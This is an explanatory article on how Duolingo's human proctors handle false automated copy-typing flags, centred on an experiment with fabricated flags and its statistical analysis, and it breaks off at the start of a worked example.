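# How skilled exam proctors respond to false AI cheating flags

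## Automated cheating flags and the people who review them

Remote proctoring is the supervision of exams that people take online, at home or elsewhere outside an exam hall. Test companies and universities use cameras, microphones and software to do this. The software searches the data from each session for behaviour that may be cheating, such as repeated glances away from the screen or an odd typing rhythm, and marks the moment with a flag, which companies also call a "signal" or "alert". In many of these systems, a flag has no effect until a trained person, called a proctor or reviewer, examines the recording and decides whether to uphold the flag.

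Some flags are false alarms, raised on sessions in which no cheating took place. If the reviewer doesn't catch the error, an honest test taker may have their score withheld. It is hard to measure how well reviewers catch these errors, because in ordinary operation nobody knows for certain which flags are wrong. In *When Machines Mislead*, Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025) got around this problem by attaching fabricated flags to sessions that proctors had already cleared. All three work for Duolingo, the language-learning company, and the sessions came from the Duolingo English Test, its online exam of English proficiency. About four in five of its test takers say they take it to apply for undergraduate or graduate study, so someone whose score is withheld can lose a university place.

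### One exam, from recording to decision

The test's technical manual (Duolingo, 2025) requires test takers to sit alone in a quiet place with a laptop or desktop computer and show a government-issued identity document to the webcam. They must agree not to wear headphones, use notes, cover their ears, look away from the screen, or speak unless a task calls for it. They take the test in Duolingo's desktop application, which keeps them from leaving the test window and blocks spelling checkers and automatic word completion. According to Duolingo's page of common questions about remote testing, the application also hinders screen sharing, virtual machines (simulated computers that run inside the real one), and copying and pasting. Someone who gets an answer from a chatbot on a hidden phone therefore has to type it out by hand, which leaves traces.

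Two cameras run throughout the test. The webcam films the test taker's face and upper body, while a phone or tablet films the screen, the keyboard and the area around them. Duolingo, which sells the test, claims that the two views leave no blind spots. The second camera does give a proctor footage to check when a flag concerns typing. Duolingo also keeps the audio, a screen recording, the keystrokes and the mouse movements.

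Detectors then analyse this material. One compares written answers with a large body of internet text and with earlier test takers' answers. Another estimates whether a chatbot wrote the answer. Some compare typing and mouse movements across accounts to find a hired stand-in who takes the test for several people. Others search the audio for the notification sounds of known devices. Duolingo says its proctoring covers more than 75 behavioural and environmental factors.

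Human review starts after the test taker has finished and the application has uploaded the session, and Duolingo allows 48 hours for the whole process. The proctor can pause the recording, slow it down or speed it up. Belzak and colleagues study the flag for possible copy-typing, which means typing out text from another source instead of composing an answer. Under fairly strict written instructions, proctors must treat this flag as a preliminary alert, not as proof, and review the recording themselves for corroborating evidence, such as a phone or a sheet of notes in view. They may uphold the flag if they find such evidence and reject it if they don't. No penalty follows automatically, and the proctor has final authority over whether misconduct occurred.

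Each session as a whole receives one of three decisions, "OK", "Rules Broken" or "Cheating", according to a Duolingo article on differences between proctors. Only an "OK" gives the test taker a certified score to send to a university. If the decision is "Cheating", Duolingo also suspends the person from the test. Test takers can appeal certain invalid results within 72 hours, and the company replies within four business days.

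In a job advertisement for proctors, Duolingo asks for expert English, a background in language teaching, assessment or proctoring, and the ability to read gestures, facial expressions and behavioural cues from video. New proctors train for several weeks and work with a senior mentor before they review alone, according to Duolingo's introduction to its proctoring. They then complete monthly calibration sets, in which the company measures their accuracy against known expert verdicts, and have an expected time for each review. The advertisement does not list knowledge of keystroke analysis or statistics as a requirement. A proctor is therefore well placed to judge whether a test taker is reading from something beside the screen, but has no special expertise in judging whether a typing model has made a mistake.

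Sources disagree on how many proctors review each session. Duolingo's 2025 manual states that at least two proctors review every session independently, with a senior proctor or an operations manager as a third level when necessary. TOEFL Resources, a blog about English tests, gives different figures from an online question session on the test's security, where the blogger asked about this: one proctor reviews about 90% of tests, two review about 10%, and more than two review a small number. The job advertisement fits the blog's figures better, since it describes the proctor as the first human to evaluate each session and mentions a second review only for complex or borderline cases. Belzak and colleagues report that only one proctor reviewed each genuine flag in their data, meaning a flag that the detector itself produced in normal operation.

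Part of this conflict may come from what Duolingo counts as a review. In its blog post introducing proctoring, the company describes a second tier of proctors who spend most of their time on the interview portion of the test, so a second person could see a session without ruling on the typing. The post is undated, and practice may have changed. The most direct evidence on copy-typing flags in 2025, from Belzak and colleagues, suggests that one person reviewed each flag, so a proctor who wrongly upheld one could not count on a colleague to catch the mistake.

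### Live proctors and course instructors

Duolingo uses asynchronous proctoring, in which software records the session and a person reviews it later. In live proctoring, a person supervises the exam over the internet as it happens. ETS, the American organisation behind the TOEFL, an older English test, uses both live proctors and AI for the test's home edition. The live proctor confirms the test taker's identity, scans the room before the start, flags suspicious activity and, according to ETS's account of home testing, intervenes if necessary.

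Whether a proctor watches live or reviews a recording matters for false alarms. A live proctor who sees a test taker's eyes wander can step in immediately and may hear an innocent explanation. But she has to react quickly, and in some systems she supervises several people at a time. A reviewer of recordings watches one session at a time and can replay a moment as often as she likes, but she cannot ask the test taker anything.

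Duolingo presents recorded review as the better method, partly because it argues that a live session leaves no evidence except the proctor's memory. This fairly describes many exam halls, but not all live proctoring. ETS watches home sessions live and also records them in full.

In a third arrangement, common in university courses, the software sends its flags to the instructor who set the exam. The instructor knows the students, can compare an answer with earlier work and can talk to the student who was flagged. But reviewing flags is a small part of an instructor's job, and few instructors will have anything like monthly calibration against expert verdicts. Findings about full-time proctors should not be assumed to apply to instructors without further evidence.

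### How the copy-typing detector works

People composing a text tend to type in bursts, stopping to search for a word or going back to change something. People copying a finished text don't have to decide what comes next, so they pause in other places, such as where they look up to read the next few words. The copy-typing detector uses keystroke timing to detect this difference.

Duolingo's engineers represent a written answer as a sequence of keystroke events. For each event, the software records measurements such as how long the test taker held the key down and how much time passed before the next key. A trained model combines the rhythm over short runs of keys with characteristics of the whole answer to produce a single score. Belzak and colleagues give this score as a logit, the logarithm of the odds that the answer is a transcription. A score of zero means even odds, and the further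 the score falls below zero, the more the typing resembles ordinary composition.

The company chooses a threshold, and the detector flags every session whose score is above it. A lower threshold catches more test takers who copy-type but also flags more who do not. Belzak and colleagues estimate that, at the threshold used in their experiment, the detector flags about 1% of test takers who were not copy-typing.

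The 1% figure is the company's own estimate. The experiment did not test it, and Belzak and colleagues give no confidence interval, referring readers to another Duolingo paper for the model's validation. They describe 1% as an upper bound on false positives in the absence of human review. That makes sense for this one flag, because a proctor who reviews it can remove a false alarm but cannot add one. An honest person's chance of getting a false alarm of any kind could be higher, because the same session is also checked by detectors for gaze, sound, plagiarism and other signs of cheating, each of which makes its own errors.

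The 1% is the false-positive rate, the share of honest sessions that the detector flags. It is also easy to misread as the share of flags that are wrong. Sensitivity is the share of cheating sessions that the detector flags. The base rate is the share of all sessions in which the cheating in question occurs. Precision is the share of flags that are correct.

For a proctor, the detector's most relevant measure is mainly its precision, the proportion of flags that are correct, because the flagged sessions she reviews include both correct flags and false alarms. Precision depends on the detector's sensitivity, its false-positive rate and the base rate of copy-typing. If few people copy-type, a large proportion of flags can be false alarms even when the false-positive rate is low, because there are so many honest sessions. Belzak and colleagues report neither the detector's sensitivity at their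 threshold nor the base rate of copy-typing, so readers can't tell from the 1% figure alone how often a flagged person is honest.

### Why honest people set off detectors

All these detectors measure behavior that goes along with cheating, but honest people do the same things for other reasons. A test taker who works out a complete sentence in her head and then types it in one steady run may show few of the hesitations that usually accompany composition, so her typing rhythm could resemble transcription. In a report on its own researchers' work on keystroke detection, Bucknell University lists differences among keyboards, individual typing habits and the potential for false positives among the limitations of the research. The lead researcher cautions that the method is not ready to be the sole basis for judging misconduct.

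Gaze is, if anything, more ambiguous. Many people look at the ceiling or the wall while they think, and on video this can be hard to tell from a look at hidden notes. In *AI-assisted Gaze Detection for Proctoring Online Exams*, Shih, Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe a tool they built for Duolingo's proctors. It plots the test taker's gaze direction in each video frame as a point on a chart. A proctor who notices a suspicious glance can select the region around that point, and the timeline highlights every other moment when the test taker looked the same way. Twenty looks at one spot beside the keyboard are stronger evidence of cheating than the same number scattered in all directions. But the chart shows only the angle of the gaze, not where it lands on the screen, and Shih and colleagues warn against using it alone to decide that someone is looking away.

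False sound flags often come from another person's device. The detector checks for known notification sounds, and a flatmate's phone in the next room makes the same chime as a phone hidden under the desk. Duolingo lists background noise among the ordinary conditions that its proctors must distinguish from suspicious behaviour.

### Automation bias

The company relies on human review in all of these cases, but review works only if the reviewer judges somewhat independently of the flag. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of seeking or weighing other evidence. Psychologists first studied it largely in aviation, and they distinguish two errors it causes. In an error of commission, the kind a false alarm can lead to, a person acts on a wrong suggestion, as when a proctor upholds a copy-typing flag although the recording shows no sign of copying. In an error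 of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not point it out, as when a proctor overlooks a sheet of notes in an unflagged part of the video.

The two errors harm different people, since omission lets a cheat through and commission punishes someone honest. For Duolingo's proctors, the risk of omission depends on how they watch the sessions. The job advertisement requires them to review sessions from end to end. But according to a description on the e-Assessment Association's page for its *AI in Test Delivery* award, which Duolingo's system won, highlighted moments let reviewers concentrate on the relevant segments "rather than watching hours of video". A proctor who works this way saves time but is less likely to notice what no detector flagged.

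Errors of commission, in which proctors uphold a false flag, are harder for outsiders to detect. In its article on differences between proctors, Duolingo reports that about 90% of proctors agreed with the automated plagiarism detector when it identified plagiarism, and it counts this among the reasons decisions have become more consistent. That figure could result from an accurate detector or from proctors upholding whatever it flags.

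The worry is limited for plagiarism flags, because the proctor's screen shows the overlapping text and she can check the match herself. A copy-typing flag, however, is based on timing differences that nobody can reliably judge from video. When the recording shows no phone, notes or telling eye movements, the proctor has to decide whether the test taker is innocent or the model has detected something she cannot see. Duolingo's instructions favour the first interpretation, but a proctor who trusts the detector has a reason to prefer the second.

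## The Duolingo experiment with fabricated flags

Belzak and colleagues tested how proctors respond to false flags in practice by sending cleared sessions back to them with fabricated copy-typing flags attached. The correct decision was always to reject the flag.

### How the researchers planted the flags

The researchers ran the procedure twice in 2025, in January and February (Study 1) and in July (Study 2). Each study used 170 sessions. A session qualified only if the copy-typing detector had not flagged it and the test taker had received a certified score.

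In *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval*, a talk to software engineers, Ortmann Lee (2026) says the proctors saw an AI flag with an instruction to check a specific moment of the recording for copy-typing. The session was mixed in with their ordinary work, and they did not know it was part of an experiment. Proctors who know that some flags are fake will probably look harder at all of them, and the researchers wanted to see how they normally work. Test takers' certified scores stood whatever the proctors decided.

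Certification doesn't prove honesty, so a few of the 170 test takers may have copied without the detector or the first proctor noticing. A proctor who upheld the planted flag on such a session would have been right by luck. Belzak and colleagues say that future work needs sessions whose honesty has been verified independently. But every session had passed both the detector and a human review, so hidden cheats should be rare and can't account for more than a small part of the upheld flags.

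Ordinary disagreement between proctors is harder to rule out. The paper mainly compares planted flags with genuine ones. The researchers could also have sent back some cleared sessions without a flag, to measure how often a second proctor finds fault with a recording the first one passed. Without that comparison, it is unclear exactly how much of the result the flag caused. But disagreement alone is unlikely to explain a figure near 50%, because certified scores would be very unreliable if proctors reversed each other that often on unflagged sessions.

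### The original and the revised guidelines

Duolingo revised its guidelines for copy-typing flags on 28 March 2025, between the two studies. The guidelines list the kinds of evidence that can support a flag, and the revision removed "Irregular Typing Patterns" from that list. The detector also measures irregular typing, so under the original list a proctor could treat the flag as evidence for itself.

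Proctors now follow the revised instructions. Ortmann Lee says the revision shifted the emphasis to two points: proctors, not the AI, make the final decision, and they must find independent evidence in the video before upholding a flag. Her team changed the wording, which she calls a "simple copy change", but not the detector or the proctors' screen.

The revision deleted a weak kind of evidence, told proctors more firmly that the decision was theirs, and set a condition for upholding a flag. Because Study 2 tested these changes together, its results can't show which of them had an effect. A company that copied only the reminder about final authority might not get the same improvement.

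### What the 50% and the 71% measure

Proctors rejected an estimated 50% of the planted flags in Study 1 and 71% in Study 2. Belzak and colleagues estimated these figures with a mixed-effects logistic regression, a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes that come in clusters, rather than simply counting decisions. Each cluster is one proctor's decisions. Some proctors may distrust flags and reject most of them while others uphold nearly all, so researchers learn less from ten decisions by one proctor than from one decision each by ten proctors.

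Duolingo's proctors do differ in this way. In its article on the subject, Duolingo reports small to moderate variability in their decisions, about as much as there is among emergency nurses who judge how ill a patient is. The model allows for this by giving each proctor a separate term. In a simple form it looks like this:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × S + u

Here p is the probability that a proctor rejects a planted flag, and p / (1 − p) is the odds of rejection. S is 0 in Study 1 and 1 in Study 2. The term u represents how sceptical of flags an individual proctor is. It is zero for a typical proctor, positive for a more sceptical one, and negative for a more trusting one.

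The published figures fit this equation. A probability of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so a is about 0. Belzak and colleagues report that b is 0.880, which multiplies the odds of rejection by e^0.880, or about 2.4. Odds of 2.4 to 1 equal a probability of 71%.

The two percentages describe a typical proctor, for whom u is zero, rather than the average over all proctors. In Study 2, the typical rate and the average differ. For three imaginary proctors with u values of −1, 0 and 1, the model predicts rejection rates of 27%, 50% and 73% in Study 1, which average 50%. In Study 2, it predicts 47%, 71% and 87%, which average 68%, slightly below the typical proctor's 71%. The more proctors differ, the further the average falls below 71%.

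The change from Study 1 to Study 2 has a p-value of .001, which means that if the true rejection rate had stayed the same, chance would produce a difference at least this large about once in a thousand times. The size of the change is much less certain. The 95% confidence interval for b, calculated from the coefficient and the p-value, is roughly 0.36 to 1.40. Starting from 50%, that corresponds to a rejection rate in Study 2 between 59% and 80%.

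### What happened to genuine flags

Proctors also rejected a larger share of genuine flags, 13% in Study 2 compared with 9% in Study 1 (p = .003). Per hundred flags of each kind, the typical proctor in Study 2 rejected about 21 more planted flags and 4 more genuine ones than in Study 1.

The experiment could not establish whether those four additional rejections were mistakes, because some genuine flags are false alarms. If the flagged test takers were honest, the revised guidelines helped them too, but if they had copied and left no trace on video, the guidelines let more cheats through. Belzak and colleagues take the increase as a sign of a trade-off between false positives and false negatives, which is reasonable as a warning, since a rule that demands visible evidence will protect anyone who hides the evidence well.

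### Differences by nationality

Belzak and colleagues also compared planted flags on sessions by Western, Chinese and Indian test takers.

| Test taker's nationality | Planted flags rejected, Study 1 | Planted flags rejected, Study 2 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 68% | 87% | +19 |
| Chinese | 18% | 71% | +53 |
| Indian | 40% | 58% | +18 |

In Study 1, proctors using the original guidelines upheld 82% of the fabricated flags on Chinese test takers and 32% of those on Western ones. All of the test takers had certified scores, and none had triggered the detector.

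However, each group contained only 15 to 30 people, so a figure such as the 40% for Indian test takers could easily be 20 points off in either direction. A few recordings of people who happened to look down a lot could shift a group's result considerably. Belzak and colleagues acknowledge that the small samples limited this part of their analysis.

The change for Chinese test takers is large enough to remain fairly convincing despite this doubt. Even if each group had only 15 people and each session had one review, chance would produce a rise from 3 rejections to 11 only about once in a hundred times. But this calculation treats every review as independent. If two or three proctors handled most of the Chinese test takers' sessions, the evidence would be weaker.

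Under the revised guidelines, the gap between Western and Chinese test takers shrank from 50 points to 16, but the gap between Western and Indian test takers barely changed, at 28 points in Study 1 and 29 in Study 2. Proctors rejected more planted flags on Indian test takers than before, but they did the same for Western test takers. Belzak and colleagues' conclusion that the revised guidelines reduced the differences between nationalities without eliminating them therefore doesn't hold for Indian test takers. In Study 2, proctors still upheld about two in five of the planted flags on Indian test takers' sessions, the highest share of any group.

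One possible cause is that proctors judge people from their own part of the world more leniently. Shortly before, Belzak, Burstein and von Davier (2025) had tested in *Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring* whether the gender, age or nationality of the proctor or the test taker affects whether the proctor finds a rule violation. Gender and age made no difference, but nationality may have. Proctors were generally less likely to find violations among test takers of similar nationality to their own, and more likely among others. Psychologists call this in-group favouring and out-group disfavouring.

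In-group bias could explain the planted-flag results if few of the proctors were Chinese or Indian. But the table breaks down the percentages only by the test taker's nationality, so it can't show whether Chinese proctors treated Chinese test takers differently. It is equally possible that proctors of all backgrounds expect people from certain countries to cheat more often. A company could reduce in-group bias by changing which proctor reviews which session, but that wouldn't change an expectation that all proctors share.

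Belzak, Burstein and von Davier also found signs that decisions based on AI flags are less prone to in-group bias than decisions based on human evaluation alone, although they say this needs more research. This is compatible with the experiment with planted flags, in which proctors responded to the same kind of flag very differently depending on whose session was flagged. If every proctor simply follows the flag, nationality has little influence on the outcome. But when the flag is wrong, someone has to overrule it, and proctors may be more willing to do that for some people than for others. A detector could therefore make decisions more uniform overall while its false flags still affect some groups more than others.

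### Did the revised guidelines cause the improvement?

Belzak and colleagues compared proctors in winter with proctors in summer. They did not randomly assign proctors to the original or revised guidelines during the same weeks, so anything else that changed between February and July could have contributed to the rise from 50% to 71%.

Duolingo's normal management of its proctors may have made some of them more careful with copy-typing flags, even if the guidelines had stayed the same. Regardless of any experiment, the company monitors variability in proctors' decisions every month, investigates increases and retrains proctors whose decisions are unusual. Duolingo says this is partly why decisions became more consistent over time, and that variability in one common judgment, whether someone is looking away too much, fell by more than half on one measure.

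When a company rewrites its instructions for one kind of flag, proctors also learn that the company is worried about that flag, and they may examine it more closely for a while, whatever the new instructions are. Study 2 took place more than three months after the revision, so a brief increase in attention is a less likely explanation for the improvement. The study can't show whether the improvement lasted beyond July.

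There are good reasons to think that the revised guidelines caused much of the change. It was large, it came after the revision, and it went in the intended direction. Removing typing patterns from the list of acceptable evidence should make a difference in exactly those sessions where the video shows nothing else. But the 21 points are best read as the difference between two periods, and we don't know how much of it the guidelines explain.

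Belzak and colleagues also leave out how many proctors took part and how many reviews they made. If only ten people handled the planted flags, two of them changing their habits could have shifted the result considerably, whereas the same result from a hundred proctors would be much stronger evidence about proctors in general. The model's separate term for each proctor partly accounts for this, but the spread among proctors can't be estimated well from only a few of them. Belzak and colleagues don't make clear whether the same people reviewed sessions in both studies. If not, staff changes could explain part of the improvement.

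### How planted flags differ from real false alarms

The researchers planted flags on sessions that the detector had scored as clearly honest, whereas real false alarms occur on sessions it scored as suspicious. The two kinds of session may look different on video. An honest but unusually steady typist may stare at one place for a long time and make few corrections, which a proctor looking for signs of copying could take as support for the flag. A planted flag more often points to a moment when the test taker is visibly hesitating and rewriting.

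Using only certified sessions adds to this difference. A proctor had already found every recording in the experiment acceptable, whereas some honest people who set off the detector will have recordings that look suspicious. The planted flags were therefore probably easier to reject than real false alarms, and the experiment may overstate how well proctors protect honest people.

Fabricated flags could also be harder to dismiss than real false alarms. A flag that points to a random moment might confuse a proctor who is used to finding something where she is told to look, and she could conclude that the detector picked up a pattern too subtle for her to see. When a real false alarm points to a steady burst of typing, she might recognise what triggered it and find an innocent explanation. Belzak and colleagues say only that planted flags may not capture the full complexity of genuine ones. The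 selection of clearly honest sessions seems the stronger influence, but only an experiment with verified real false alarms could settle the question.

The results also cover only copy-typing flags. A proctor can check a flag for headphones by looking at the test taker's ears, or a flag for a suspicious sound by listening again, but has no such direct check for typing rhythm. Proctors may therefore do better with other kinds of false flags, and Belzak and colleagues recommend testing a broader range.

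### How the researchers describe their results

The paper appeared as a work in progress at a conference on AI in educational measurement, and its discussion doesn't always match its figures. Belzak and colleagues call the increase for Western test takers significant, although its p-value is .104. If the guidelines had no effect, a change that large would still occur about one time in ten, and researchers in this field normally require a chance below one in twenty. The guidelines may well have helped Western test takers, since their rise of 19 points is close to the overall rise of 21, but the group was too small to show it.

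The discussion also says that proctors accepted about one in three planted flags, but the results give 50% for Study 1 and 29% for Study 2, with a midpoint of about 40%. The 29% is the figure for a typical proctor. An average over all proctors in Study 2 would be somewhat higher and could reach a third, but the same kind of adjustment would not lower the 50% in Study 1. A reader who remembers only "one in three" will overestimate how well proctors did under the original guidelines.

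The conclusion is similarly mild in stating that proctors "generally identified and rejected" the planted flags, and that their acceptance of some flags highlights the risk of relying too much on AI. "Generally" is fair for Study 2 but a poor description of Study 1, in which the typical proctor was as likely to uphold a planted flag as to reject it.

Ortmann Lee was far blunter in her talk the following year. She said proctors accepted half of the fabricated flags even though they score above 90% on the company's calibration sets, and that this "coin flip rate" strongly suggested automation bias. In her account, proctors deferred to the AI without considering whether any evidence supported its flags. She said the result alarmed her team because the exam influences university admissions and visa decisions.

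Her description of the 50% is more accurate than "one in three", but the experiment doesn't fully support her explanation. Proctors in Study 1 rejected planted flags more than five times as often as genuine ones, so at least some of them were responding to what they saw in the recordings. The paper's abstract uses a different term, confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to read unclear evidence in its favour. A proctor with this bias might watch the whole recording carefully and then count an innocent glance at the keyboard as proof. A proctor who never looked for evidence would make the same decision, so a company can't tell from upheld flags alone which of these its proctors are doing.

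Ortmann Lee also simplifies the improvement in her talk, calling it a 21% increase in rejections when the rate rose by 21 percentage points, a relative increase of 42%. She leaves out the rise in rejected genuine flags. She says the new result more closely matches sessions in production, the company's normal operation. She probably means that more of the decisions now agreed with the original ones, since all of these test takers had received certified scores.

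### Why 50% is not the rate of false accusations

Ortmann Lee's passing remark that proctors were falsely accusing people half the time applies only to decisions on planted flags. It does not mean that half of the people Duolingo accuses of copy-typing are innocent, or that half of its honest test takers are accused. She stressed that the decisions on planted flags harmed no test takers.

An honest test taker is accused of copy-typing only if the detector flags her by mistake and a proctor upholds the flag. Duolingo estimates that the detector flags at most 1% of people who did not copy, or up to 100 in 10,000. If proctors treated 100 such flags as they treated the planted ones, they would uphold about 50 under the original guidelines and 29 under the revised ones, or about 0.5% and 0.3% of the 10,000 honest test takers.

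These numbers are only an illustration. Real false alarms may be harder to reject than planted flags, which would bring the number of wrongly upheld flags closer to 100. The share of accused people who are innocent also depends on how many test takers copy. If 500 others had copied and been caught, 29 wrongly upheld flags would be a small part of all accusations. If only 30 had, nearly half of the accused would be innocent.

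## Measuring whether reviewers weigh the evidence or follow the flag

Duolingo's proctors upheld half of the planted flags under the original guidelines, yet Ortmann Lee says they consistently score above 90% on the company's calibration sets. Both can be true, because a reviewer can score well without being able to recognise a false alarm.

### How a reviewer who upholds everything can score 90%

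Suppose a calibration set has 100 flagged sessions, and 90 of the flags are correct. A reviewer who upholds every flag without watching a recording gets 90 answers right. A careful reviewer who upholds 85 of the 90 correct flags and rejects 8 of the 10 false ones gets 93. Both would look like good proctors to the company, with scores only three points apart, although the first accuses all ten honest people in the set and the second accuses two.

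The problem could also go unnoticed if a calibration set contains very few false alarms of this kind. Proctors rule on whole sessions, and most sessions have no copy-typing flag. If only 2 sessions in 100 had a false one, a proctor who upheld both would lose two points. Or the sets may contain plenty of false alarms, but proctors catch them because they know they are being tested. Neither Ortmann Lee nor Duolingo's technical manual gives the mix of sessions in the calibration sets, so all of these explanations are unconfirmed.

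It is also unclear what counts as a right answer. Duolingo's job advertisement mentions known expert verdicts, but the manual describes a calibration tool that compares each proctor's decision with what most proctors decided about the same session. The proctor sees the majority's answer immediately afterwards.

A majority vote corrects a mistake only if most proctors don't make it. In Study 2, proctors upheld 29% of planted flags. If five proctors each had that chance of upholding a false flag and decided independently, the majority would uphold it only 15% of the time. But in Study 1, proctors upheld 82% of the planted flags on Chinese test takers. At that rate, a majority of five would uphold the false flag 96% of the time, and the tool would then report a correct rejection to the proctor as a mistake. The 82% comes from only 28 test takers, but the same thing happens with any kind of flag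 that most proctors get wrong.

Duolingo retrains proctors whose decisions are unusual. This should catch careless proctors, but it could also single out one who rejects many false alarms that her colleagues uphold.

### Agreement with the detector, and between proctors

Agreement with a detector has the same weakness as a calibration score. The share of flags that reviewers uphold depends on three things:

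share upheld = P × H + (1 − P) × F

P is the detector's precision, H is the share of correct flags that reviewers uphold, and F is the share of false flags that they uphold. If Duolingo's figure of about 90% agreement with its plagiarism detector means that proctors upheld that share of its flags, at least three explanations fit. The detector could be right 90% of the time and the reviewers never wrong (P = 90%, H = 100%, F = 0%). The detector could also be right 80% of the time, with reviewers upholding every correct flag and half of the false ones (P = 80%, H = 100%, F = 50%). Or reviewers could be upholding 90% of flags at random, whatever the detector's precision (H = F = 90%).

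Proctors upheld 91% of genuine copy-typing flags under the original guidelines, but that figure alone would be just as ambiguous. Planted flags provide a direct estimate of F.

Companies also measure whether reviewers agree with each other. In *Measuring Variability in Proctor Decision Making on High-Stakes Assessments* (2024), Belzak, Lockwood and Attali tracked proctors' decisions on an English test over time. They found that some proctors are consistently lenient and others consistently strict, and that these differences resemble a personality trait. They recommended that test companies measure this variability regularly.

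Duolingo's article about this research expresses agreement as the probability that two proctors reach the same decision about a test taker's behaviour. Proctors agreed more often about cheating, such as plagiarism, than about lesser rule violations, such as looking away too much. Duolingo finds this encouraging because a "Cheating" decision has more serious consequences.

Consistency matters, since an honest person's result shouldn't depend on which proctor she gets. But proctors would also agree perfectly if they all upheld every flag. When agreement rises after a company introduces a detector, the detector may have given proctors better evidence, or they may have started deferring to it. Duolingo's article claims that less variability makes honest test takers more likely to receive a certified score and dishonest ones less likely, but that is true only if the proctors agree on the right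 decision.

### Separating discernment from caution

Signal detection theory can separate two reasons why a reviewer might reject more false flags. She may have become better at telling honest people from cheats, or just more reluctant to uphold any flag.

The theory assumes that each recording gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. Honest sessions look less suspicious on average than sessions with copy-typing, but the two groups overlap, because some honest people stare at one spot and some cheats hide their notes well. The reviewer upholds the flag on every session that looks more suspicious than some threshold. In the standard version of the theory, the impressions in each group follow a bell curve, and the two curves are equally wide. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) applies this version to people working with automated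 aids.

Two numbers then describe the reviewer:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

In the Duolingo experiment, H is the share of genuine flags that proctors uphold and F is the share of planted flags that they uphold. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

The formulas follow from the two curves. The distance between their centres is d′, and c is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between them. The centre of the copy-typers' curve is d′/2 − c above the threshold, so z(H) = d′/2 − c. The centre of the honest people's curve is at −d′/2 − c relative to the threshold, so z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives z(H) − z(F) = d′, and adding them gives z(H) + z(F) = −2c.

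d′ measures discernment. It is zero for anyone who upholds correct and false flags equally often, whether that means 95% of each or 5% of each. c measures caution. At zero, the reviewer is as likely to uphold a false flag as to reject a correct one. A negative c means that she upholds flags on fairly weak evidence, and a positive c means that she demands strong evidence.

Belzak and colleagues don't calculate these measures, but their percentages are enough to do so:

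| Guidelines | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.91 | 0.50 | 1.34 | 0 | 1.34 | −0.67 |
| Revised | 0.87 | 0.29 | 1.13 | −0.55 | 1.68 | −0.29 |

Both discernment and caution rose. A proctor comparing one copy-typer with one honest test taker would pick out the copy-typer about 83% of the time with the d′ of 1.34 measured under the original guidelines, and about 88% of the time with the later d′ of 1.68. Even in Study 1, proctors could tell the two kinds of session apart fairly well, but they upheld flags on weak evidence.

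There is stronger evidence that proctors became more cautious than that they became more discerning. Given the uncertainty in the experiment, the rejection rate in Study 2 could be as low as 59%. At that rate, d′ would be 1.35, practically unchanged, while c would still rise to −0.45. The revised guidelines may have made proctors harder to convince without making them any better at recognising copy-typing.

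The calculation also assumes that genuine flags were correct, which nobody has verified. If some were false alarms, proctors probably upheld those less often than the correct ones, so the true H is higher than 0.91 and the table underestimates discernment. On the other hand, planted flags were probably easier to reject than real false alarms, so the table may overestimate discernment. Belzak and colleagues left out sessions that a proctor had escalated as borderline or complex, and the average detector score in Study 1 was −6.20, or odds of about 1 to 500 that the person was copying. The average score in Study 2 was almost the same, at −6.36, so a difference in detector scores doesn't explain the improvement.

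### Why accuracy alone can miss a change in caution

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used the same two formulas to study how an AI's recommendation affects people's judgement. They showed sets of 16 words to 290 participants in the UK and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some participants worked alone, and others received recommendations from GPT-4 that were correct 70% of the time.

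Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, but recommendations lowered c by 0.19 compared with working alone, and by 0.34 when they came with an explanation. Participants who could explore the evidence with the AI's help but received no recommendation had about the same c as those working alone. A company that measured only accuracy would have missed that the recommendations changed which mistakes people made.

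Participants were solving a word puzzle, not judging an accusation. They started out very cautious, with a c of about 1.16, so they still leaned towards answering "no" after the shift. The AI could also recommend either answer, whereas a cheating flag always points towards guilt. The experiment is therefore a reason to measure c separately, but not a basis for predicting how far a flag will move a proctor.

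People sometimes lean against accepting an AI's advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake videos. When the AI disagreed with a person's first judgement, the person adopted its advice in 34% of cases where the AI was right and in about 20% where it was wrong. Putting these shares into the formulas gives a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, which means people were poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to accept either.

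The comparison with proctors is loose, because Berger and colleagues' figures cover only cases of disagreement, and Duolingo's proctors don't record a judgement before they see the flag. But it still shows that a high rejection rate isn't enough to demonstrate discernment, because someone who rejects most advice will also reject most bad advice.

### When a low threshold is reasonable

A negative c is not necessarily a mistake, because a flag from a good detector is evidence, and a reviewer who wants to make as few errors as possible should take it into account. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that the best strategy for someone working with an alarm system is to use two thresholds, a lower one when the system has raised an alarm and a higher one when it hasn't.

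The right threshold depends on the detector's precision and on how bad each kind of mistake is. The product of c and d′ is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio: the probability of a recording at the threshold if the test taker had copied, divided by its probability if she were honest. Under the original guidelines, the ratio was e^(−0.67 × 1.34), or about 0.41. The typical proctor thus upheld a flag even when the recording was up to about 2.5 times as probable from an honest test taker as from a copy-typer. Under the revised guidelines, this factor fell to about 1.6.

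If a false accusation is as bad as missing a cheat, a factor of 2.5 is right when the system raises 2.5 correct flags for every false one, which is a precision of 71%. If a false accusation is five times as bad, precision has to be about 92% to justify the same factor.

Duolingo's guidelines are stricter than this calculation because they require corroborating evidence, so a proctor cannot uphold a flag just because the detector is usually right. This rule lets some copy-typers through, but test takers whose scores are withheld can expect that someone found a reason in the recording.

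### An example with 10,000 sessions

To see what the percentages mean for test takers, suppose that 10,000 people take the exam, 1% of them copy-type, and the detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The false-positive rate is Duolingo's estimate, but the copy-typing rate and the sensitivity are invented.

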